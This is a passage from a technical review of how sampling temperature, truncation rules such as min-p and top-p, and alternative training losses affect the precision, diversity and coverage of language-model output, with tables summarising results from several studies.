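Recall fell steadily as p went down to 0.5, where the model had almost no coverage left. Verine and colleagues summarize the result as higher precision at the expense of recall, which is right for the three stricter settings, but at p = 0.9 precision fell too. They don't explain this drop. Cutting off only the tail shouldn't make stories less plausible, so the drop may reflect noise in the nearest-neighbour estimate. The loss of recall at p = 0.9 is also not far outside the noise in such estimates, but the further decline at lower values of p is.

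These numbers come from cutting off the tail without raising the temperature, so they don't show whether also raising it could restore the lost recall, as the smoothing account would predict.

### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), by Minh Nguyen and colleagues, introduced the min-p rule and claimed that it makes high temperatures usable. It reported that human raters "consistently" scored min-p above top-p, and it also reported better results on standard benchmarks. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation.

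In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed the data and disagreed. The raters had scored three methods at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, but the original paper left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests of whether min-p beat plain sampling or top-p, in quality or diversity, at each temperature. Five were significant on their own, but after a correction for running 12 tests, only min-p's higher quality than plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. The original analysis had instead pooled all the settings, including one where top-p was 0.1, which often leaves only one token.

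Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second human study with a different task, this time applying temperature before truncating instead of after. When truncation comes first, top-p's set of tokens doesn't grow with temperature, so the first study gave little chance to see min-p's main advantage. In the second study, min-p scored higher than top-p in some high-temperature conditions. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p's quality and diversity scores there were both lower than its own scores at cooler settings, so someone who wanted the best stories would have had no reason to use those temperatures.

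Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine families and sizes of model on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. When every method got the same amount of tuning, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. With a different prompt format, min-p scored higher on 2 of 12 models. They say that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, and that they examined only the evidence from the original paper and its code.

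In later experiments, min-p protected models at high temperatures, but mainly by bringing their performance back to its level at lower temperatures. Roush and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the min-p paper, tested Qwen3.5-9B as an agent that fixes real software bugs. At t = 1, it solved 46 percent of 50 problems with either min-p or top-p. At t = 1.5, it solved 48 percent with min-p and none with top-p. La Rosa found the same pattern in question answering. Six of 13 models lost between 17 and 38 points on a multiple-choice test when t rose from 0.7 to 1.3, mostly because they never reached an answer. Every cutoff La Rosa tried recovered some of that loss. In models that kept their accuracy, no cutoff improved on plain sampling at t = 0.7 or t = 1.

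A truncation rule can also hold up at high temperature because it leaves the temperature little to change. The rule that held up best for Roush and colleagues was top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest one. Its results barely changed between t = 1 and t = 2. At the median step it kept only one token, so the temperature had no effect there.

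### Comparing methods at equal diversity

Two methods at the same temperature can differ greatly in how random their output is, so comparing them at t = 2 partly measures which one cuts off more of the tail. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, avoided this by comparing methods at equal entropy. They had the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 continue 48 news and web texts for 30 tokens, using temperature, top-k or top-p at five strengths each. Crowdworkers rated nearly 10,000 samples.

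Temperature, top-k and top-p sampling were about equally good at high entropy. At low entropy, top-p was best, followed by top-k, then temperature. Much of the apparent advantage of one method over another therefore came from comparing them at different levels of randomness.

Some of the agreement at the high end was unavoidable, because Zhang and colleagues used temperatures only from 0 to 1, and all three methods become plain sampling at their loosest setting. The study didn't test temperatures above 1 combined with a cutoff. It also compared methods at equal entropy, but entropy doesn't measure which texts a method misses, so two methods with the same entropy and ratings could still cover different amounts of what people write.

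### Heating only where it is safe

One way around the limit on cutoffs is to use information that isn't in the ranking. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) train a small add-on to detect steps where a random choice is likely to spoil the answer. They call the method selective sampling, a name that Zhang and colleagues had used for something unrelated.

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B adds up the cost of some football gear and reaches the words "So the cleats cost". Continuing with 20 leads to the correct total of 115, while continuing with 30 leads to 105. Both numbers are plausible continuations under the model, but only 20 is right. Elsewhere in the same answer, a different word would do no harm.

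Troshin and colleagues define the risk at a step as the accuracy of finishing greedily from there, minus the average accuracy of sampling one token and then finishing greedily. They estimate it by forcing each of the most probable next tokens, much as Banayeeanzade and colleagues do, and checking the final answer. They then train a linear classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal activations. When the model writes a new answer, it takes the most probable token wherever the classifier predicts high risk, and samples at the chosen temperature with min-p at 0.1 everywhere else.

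This is close to raising the temperature at the uneven positions and leaving it unchanged at the noisy ones. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against diversity as the temperature varies, for three sets of maths problems.

| Problems | Selective sampling | Min-p | Top-p | Temperature set by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
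| Minerva Prealgebra | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The gain over min-p was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and larger above that. The last column shows that the model's uncertainty is a poor guide to risk. A step can have high entropy because many words would fit or because the model can't determine the answer. Entropy doesn't distinguish these cases, but the activations seem to contain some information about which one applies.

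The method needs answers that a program can check and a new classifier for each model. About 500 problems were enough to train a classifier, and a classifier trained on one set of problems still helped on another. Troshin and colleagues measured diversity as the share of distinct word sequences among correct answers, so ten phrasings of the same solution count as diverse.

Selective sampling also might not widen coverage of hard problems, because the classifier's training labels come only from problems that greedy decoding already solves, where the top token is safe by construction. On a problem that greedy decoding gets wrong, the top token at a risky step may be the mistake, and taking it every time would rule out the correct answer. Orly and colleagues found that a higher temperature helps on these problems. Comparing pass@k with and without the classifier would show whether using it loses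 correct answers.

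## Training a model for coverage before changing the temperature

Training can change how a model ranks its tokens, which no sampling rule can do. Verine and colleagues propose training a model to cover as much of the target as possible, even if it makes more errors, and then lowering the temperature to remove the errors. Lowering the temperature is more dependable than raising it because, in their simplified model, every reduction raises precision, while an increase raises recall only up to a peak.

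Suppose that after such training, 20 acceptable tokens share 90 percent of the probability equally at some position, and the other 99,980 tokens share the remaining 10 percent equally. At t = 1, 90 percent of draws are acceptable. At t = 0.8, 99.2 percent are, and the 20 acceptable tokens are still equally likely. Lowering the temperature would exaggerate any differences between their probabilities, so the plan only works if training has made those probabilities fairly even.

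### How each loss reweights the training text

Ordinary log loss counts every token of the training text equally. Verine and colleagues compare losses that multiply each token's log loss by a weight based on the probability the model currently gives that token or the whole text. For each of three existing losses that raise precision, they build a counterpart that should raise recall.

The first pair, Trunc and TruncR, works on whole texts. Trunc drops a fixed share of the training texts, those with the lowest probability under the model, while TruncR drops those with the highest. In theory, TruncR produces a copy of the target distribution that caps the probability of the most common texts and spreads the excess proportionally over the others.

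The reason Trunc was invented is also a reason to be cautious about TruncR. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, checked 300 headlines from a dataset used to train models to summarize news. They found that 35 percent contained facts missing from the text being summarized, such as the day of the week. These headlines had an average log loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest, and made up over 80 percent of the examples with a loss above 40. An improbable text may be a neglected good example or a bad one, and a loss that favours improbable texts gives more weight to both.

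GOLD and c-Div weight individual tokens. GOLD's weight is the square root of the token's probability, Q(x). c-Div's weight is Q(x)^(1−α), which gives GOLD at α = 0.5 and log loss at α = 1. When α is above 1, less probable tokens get more weight.

TaiLr uses the weight Q(x) / (γ + (1 − γ)Q(x)), where γ is a small number, so only extremely improbable tokens lose much weight. λ-PR starts from the same weight but sets it to zero for any token whose probability is above a threshold. It also multiplies the weights by a factor that falls gradually from 1 at the first token to nearly λ at the last. The table shows the weights at the first token of a 500-token text, with γ = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1. The λ-PR threshold is then about 0.2 percent.

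| Probability under the model | GOLD | TaiLr | Log loss | c-Div, α = 1.4 | λ-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.99 | 1 | 15.8 | 0.99 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.09 | 1 | 251 | 0.09 |

GOLD gives a token with 50 percent probability 22 times as much weight as one with 0.1 percent, while c-Div gives the 0.1 percent token 12 times as much weight as the 50 percent one. The c-Div weight has no upper limit, so a single very improbable token in the training text can dominate an update. λ-PR avoids this by concentrating on tokens that are improbable, but not extremely so.

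Reproducing these losses requires the formulas rather than the published pseudocode, which uses GOLD's weight for c-Div and TaiLr's weight for λ-PR.

### Heating the target instead of the model

A short calculation shows what c-Div would produce if training worked perfectly. The updates cancel out on average when P(x) × Q(x)^(1−α) is proportional to Q(x) for every token. Solving for Q gives

Q(x) ∝ P(x)^(1/α),

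which is the target distribution at a temperature of α. With α = 1.4, two acceptable tokens with target probabilities of 90 and 10 percent would end up at 83 and 17 percent. Sampling at t = 1/1.4, or about 0.71, would restore the original 90 and 10. GOLD's ideal result is the target at t = 0.5.

Sampling at temperature 1.4 from a model trained with log loss would also turn 90 and 10 into 83 and 17. But this would heat Q, which leaks probability to unacceptable tokens, while c-Div in effect heats P, which gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero at any finite temperature. At the noisy position from the earlier examples, where the leak is 1 percent, sampling from the model at t = 1.4 reduces validity to 70 percent.

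Real training falls short of this ideal. A softmax gives every token some probability, even tokens that should have none. c-Div also penalizes very low probabilities so heavily that a network that can't predict which rare tokens will appear has to spread more probability across the tail. If training were perfect, ordinary log loss would already produce P, and nobody would need to change the loss or the temperature. The case for c-Div therefore depends on the errors real networks make, which only experiments can show.

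### Results on stories, equations and programs

For Olmo-1B on WritingPrompts, λ-PR gave the best balance of precision and recall at t = 1. It raised recall from 8.9 to 12.6 percent with almost no loss of precision.

| Loss | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 81.4% | 8.9% |
| Trunc | 85.5% | 8.9% |
| GOLD | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| TaiLr | 83.9% | 9.3% |
| TruncR | 85.5% | 9.3% |
| c-Div, α = 1.4 | 54.2% | 11.9% |
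| λ-PR, λ = 0.1 | 81.3% | 12.6% |

λ-PR raised recall by 3.7 points. If each recall estimate has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as in the earlier tests by Le Bronnec and colleagues, the difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The gain is about twice that, and the true ratio is probably lower because Verine and colleagues used half as many texts, which makes their estimates noisier. TruncR's gain of 0.4 points is weak evidence of better recall, especially since TaiLr, a loss meant to improve precision, scored the same. c-Div raised recall by 3 points but lowered precision by 27.

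Larger models gained more recall from λ-PR but lost precision. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, recall rose from 8.1 to 19.0 percent and precision fell from 77.4 to 59.9 percent. For the Alpaca-tuned Llama 3.1 at t = 0.5, recall rose from 4.4 to 26.9 percent and precision fell from 83.3 to 57.1 percent. These recall gains are too large to be sampling noise. However, odd outputs can inflate nearest-neighbour recall, and after λ-PR training over 40 percent of both models' outputs lay outside the region of human stories.

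The proposal also includes lowering the temperature, so the test is whether the extra recall remains when precision returns to its old level. When Verine and colleagues varied the temperature of the Olmo-1B story models from 0.1 to 1.8, their losses gave significantly higher recall than log loss at equal precision, and slightly higher precision at equal recall.

The multiplication task showed the same thing more cleanly, because its target is known exactly. Verine and colleagues trained the small network with c-Div at several values of α and varied t from 0.1 to 5. The curve of precision against recall for a high α lay above the curves for lower values, so training for recall and then choosing a temperature beat log loss at any temperature. But the network is tiny, with four layers and internal vectors of 32 numbers.

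The best evidence for lowering the temperature on MathQA-Python comes from the Alpaca-tuned Llama. c-Div at a temperature of 0.8 matched the reported recall of log loss at a temperature of 1 and was slightly more reliable, with a pass@1 of 8.7 compared with 6.7. As a result, its coverage was also slightly broader, with a pass@100 of about 58 compared with about 56.

At t = 0.5, the new losses also helped this model solve more programming problems. Its pass@100 rose from 47.8 with log loss to 51.6 with c-Div and 50.4 with λ-PR, while pass@1 fell by about half a point. For Olmo-1B at t = 1, all three new losses reduced pass@100, from 78.6 to 76.2 with c-Div, 73.1 with TruncR and 54.5 with λ-PR, the loss that gave Olmo-1B the best balance on stories.

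Verine and colleagues acknowledge that their losses can be less stable than log loss. They fine-tuned the story and program models from a checkpoint already trained with log loss for one pass through the data. The experiments used the new losses only to fine-tune models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show what would happen if a developer used such a loss from the beginning of training or on a much larger model.

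An outside test of λ-PR was discouraging. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) used it with the original paper's settings to fine-tune six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca. The 12-billion-parameter Mistral model then wrote the most varied story endings of any version tested, but a judging model rated their quality 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.8 after training with log loss. The rest of the training setup differed from the original, which may explain part of the gap. They trained small adapters on a compressed model at a learning rate 200 times as high. They also didn't lower the λ-PR model's temperature for this comparison, which is the second half of the proposal.

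### Tempered Focal loss

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of diversity in fine-tuning to the model neglecting rare patterns in the new data and forgetting some of what it learned before. Their Tempered Focal loss, or TOFU, published in May 2026, combines an existing remedy for each problem.

The remedy for forgetting is GEM, a loss with a game-theoretic derivation. But Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that it has the same gradient as log loss computed on the model's distribution at a temperature below 1. At the setting they chose for TOFU, training fits the distribution at t = 0.8 to the data, and people then sample at t = 1. A perfect fit would make the distribution at t = 1 equal to the target at a temperature of 1/0.8, or 1.25, as would c-Div with α = 1.25. In practice, fine-tuning stops well before that point, so the two losses can produce different models.

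The remedy for neglect is focal loss, which comes from computer vision and gives less weight to examples the model already predicts well. If p is the probability of the correct token, the weight in TOFU is

(1 − p)³ − 3p(1 − p)² log p.

This value is 0.004 at p = 90 percent, 0.38 at 50 percent and 1.02 at 0.1 percent. It never exceeds about 1.3, so a bizarre token in the data cannot dominate training as it can with c-Div.

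The table gives results for the Mistral model, which wrote ten endings for each of 100 short stories at t = 1 with top-p at 0.9. Lower Self-BLEU means more variety.

| Training | Self-BLEU | Quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Log loss | 22.5 | 4.8 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 |
| λ-PR | 3.7 | 2.5 |

TOFU nearly restored the base model's variety while keeping most of the quality gained in fine-tuning, and the ranking was similar for the other models. But Self-BLEU uses no reference text, so these scores measure variety, not coverage. GEM and TOFU also have heating built into their training, so a stricter comparison would sample the log-loss model at a higher temperature.

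The maths tests measure a form of coverage, pass@k, based on 16 answers per problem. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, TOFU raised pass@k from 30.9 to 38.6 percent on MinervaMath, a set of science-related problems, and from 81.7 to 88.0 percent on GSM8K. The average success rate fell slightly on MinervaMath and from 60.1 to 46.8 percent on GSM8K, so the model solved more problems at least once, but its answers were correct less often.

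Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled the TOFU and GEM models at t = 0.3, so these runs come close to training for breadth and then lowering the temperature. At t = 1, these models' results varied too much from run to run, since one wrong token could ruin a whole solution. But the researchers kept the log-loss model at t = 1. A lower temperature might have improved its coverage too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

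### Training with sparsemax

*TS2* (Xu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) uses sparsemax instead of softmax during fine-tuning, then switches back to softmax for sampling. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every logit and sets any negative result to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the results add up to one. Unlike softmax, it can give a token a probability of exactly zero.

The logits from the first example, 4 for "sofa", 3 for "bed", 2 for "roof" and 0 for "of", show why this could preserve diversity. The sparsemax threshold is 3, so "sofa" gets 100 percent and the others get nothing. If "sofa" is the correct token, the sparsemax loss is already zero and training stops raising its logit, whereas log loss would keep raising it indefinitely. When the software later applies a softmax to the same logits, "bed" still gets 24 percent and "roof" 9 percent.

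With a full vocabulary, the same early stop can leave most of the softmax probability in the tail. Sparsemax gives the top token all the probability once its logit is at least 1 higher than any other. If 99,999 other tokens had logits exactly 1 lower, softmax would give the top token only 0.003 percent. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the softmax probability of every token that sparsemax sets to zero, except the correct one. When they removed the penalty, variety rose sharply and the quality of the answers collapsed, much as it does at a very high temperature.

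However, the penalty partly undoes the early stop. Once sparsemax gives the correct token all the probability, the penalty equals ordinary log loss multiplied by an adjustable weight. Training then pushes the model towards a single token again, with a strength set by that weight.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They generated 32 answers to each chat prompt, had a reward model pick the best, and compared it with an answer from GPT-4. The sparsemax-trained model won 33.1 percent of the time, compared with 31.5 percent for GEM and 29.8 percent for log loss. It also produced the most varied answers, poems and stories, but none of the variety scores compared the output with a target.

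HumanEval, a set of programming problems, gives the better evidence on coverage. Pass@100 was 87.0 percent with sparsemax training, 83.4 with GEM and about 73 with log loss. The results on six standard tests are much weaker evidence because most of those tests are multiple-choice. The sparsemax-trained model found the right answer within 32 attempts 88.9 percent of the time, against 75.7 for GEM, which Xu and colleagues interpret as better retention of knowledge. But blind guessing among four options would succeed within 32 attempts 99.99 percent of the time, so a model can improve this score just by becoming less certain.

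### Soft Preference Learning

The remedies so far change how a model imitates example texts. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) change the later stage, in which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Both RLHF and a simpler alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), reward preferred answers and penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence multiplied by a weight, typically 0.01 to 0.1.

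A small weight makes the result extremely lopsided. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer one answer, 20 percent prefer the other, and the reference model gives both equal probability. Ideal training would raise these 4 to 1 odds to the power of 1 over the weight. At a weight of 0.1, the odds become 4¹⁰, or about a million to 1, and the minority answer practically disappears.

The divergence is the difference of two terms: a cross-entropy, which is high when the model writes texts that the reference model considers unlikely, minus the entropy of the model's own output. Soft Preference Learning gives each term its own weight. With h for the entropy weight and c for the cross-entropy weight, the ideal outcome is

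(DPO distribution)^(c/h), rescaled to sum to one,

where the DPO distribution is the ideal outcome at a single weight of c. This is whole-text temperature with t = h/c, which sampling software can't apply exactly but training can approximate.

At c = 0.1 and h = 0.2, the whole-text temperature is 2, and the odds in the example fall from a million to 1 to about 1,000 to 1. Restoring the original 80/20 split takes h = 1, a whole-text temperature of 10. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declines at high settings and a middle value works best. One possible reason is that some disagreement in the data is noise. Raters disagreed on 37 percent of the comparisons in the study's dataset, and a model that reproduced every disagreement in proportion would reproduce the mistakes too.

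They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO version kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a per-token temperature of 1.4, its stories became more varied, but some broke down into non-words and fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning at a whole-text temperature of 2 gave a similar increase in variety with much less garbled text.

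Applying a higher temperature exactly to the distribution over whole texts can favour continuations that have gone wrong. The trained model may have avoided this because it only approximates the resulting distribution and learns from complete, mostly readable answers.

The story test counted features such as names, genders and family relationships, so it measured variety. On difficult maths problems, Slocum and colleagues found that 30 to 40 percent of the DPO model's samples were duplicates. Soft Preference Learning produced more varied reasoning and higher accuracy when the model had several attempts, which is evidence of wider coverage of solvable problems.
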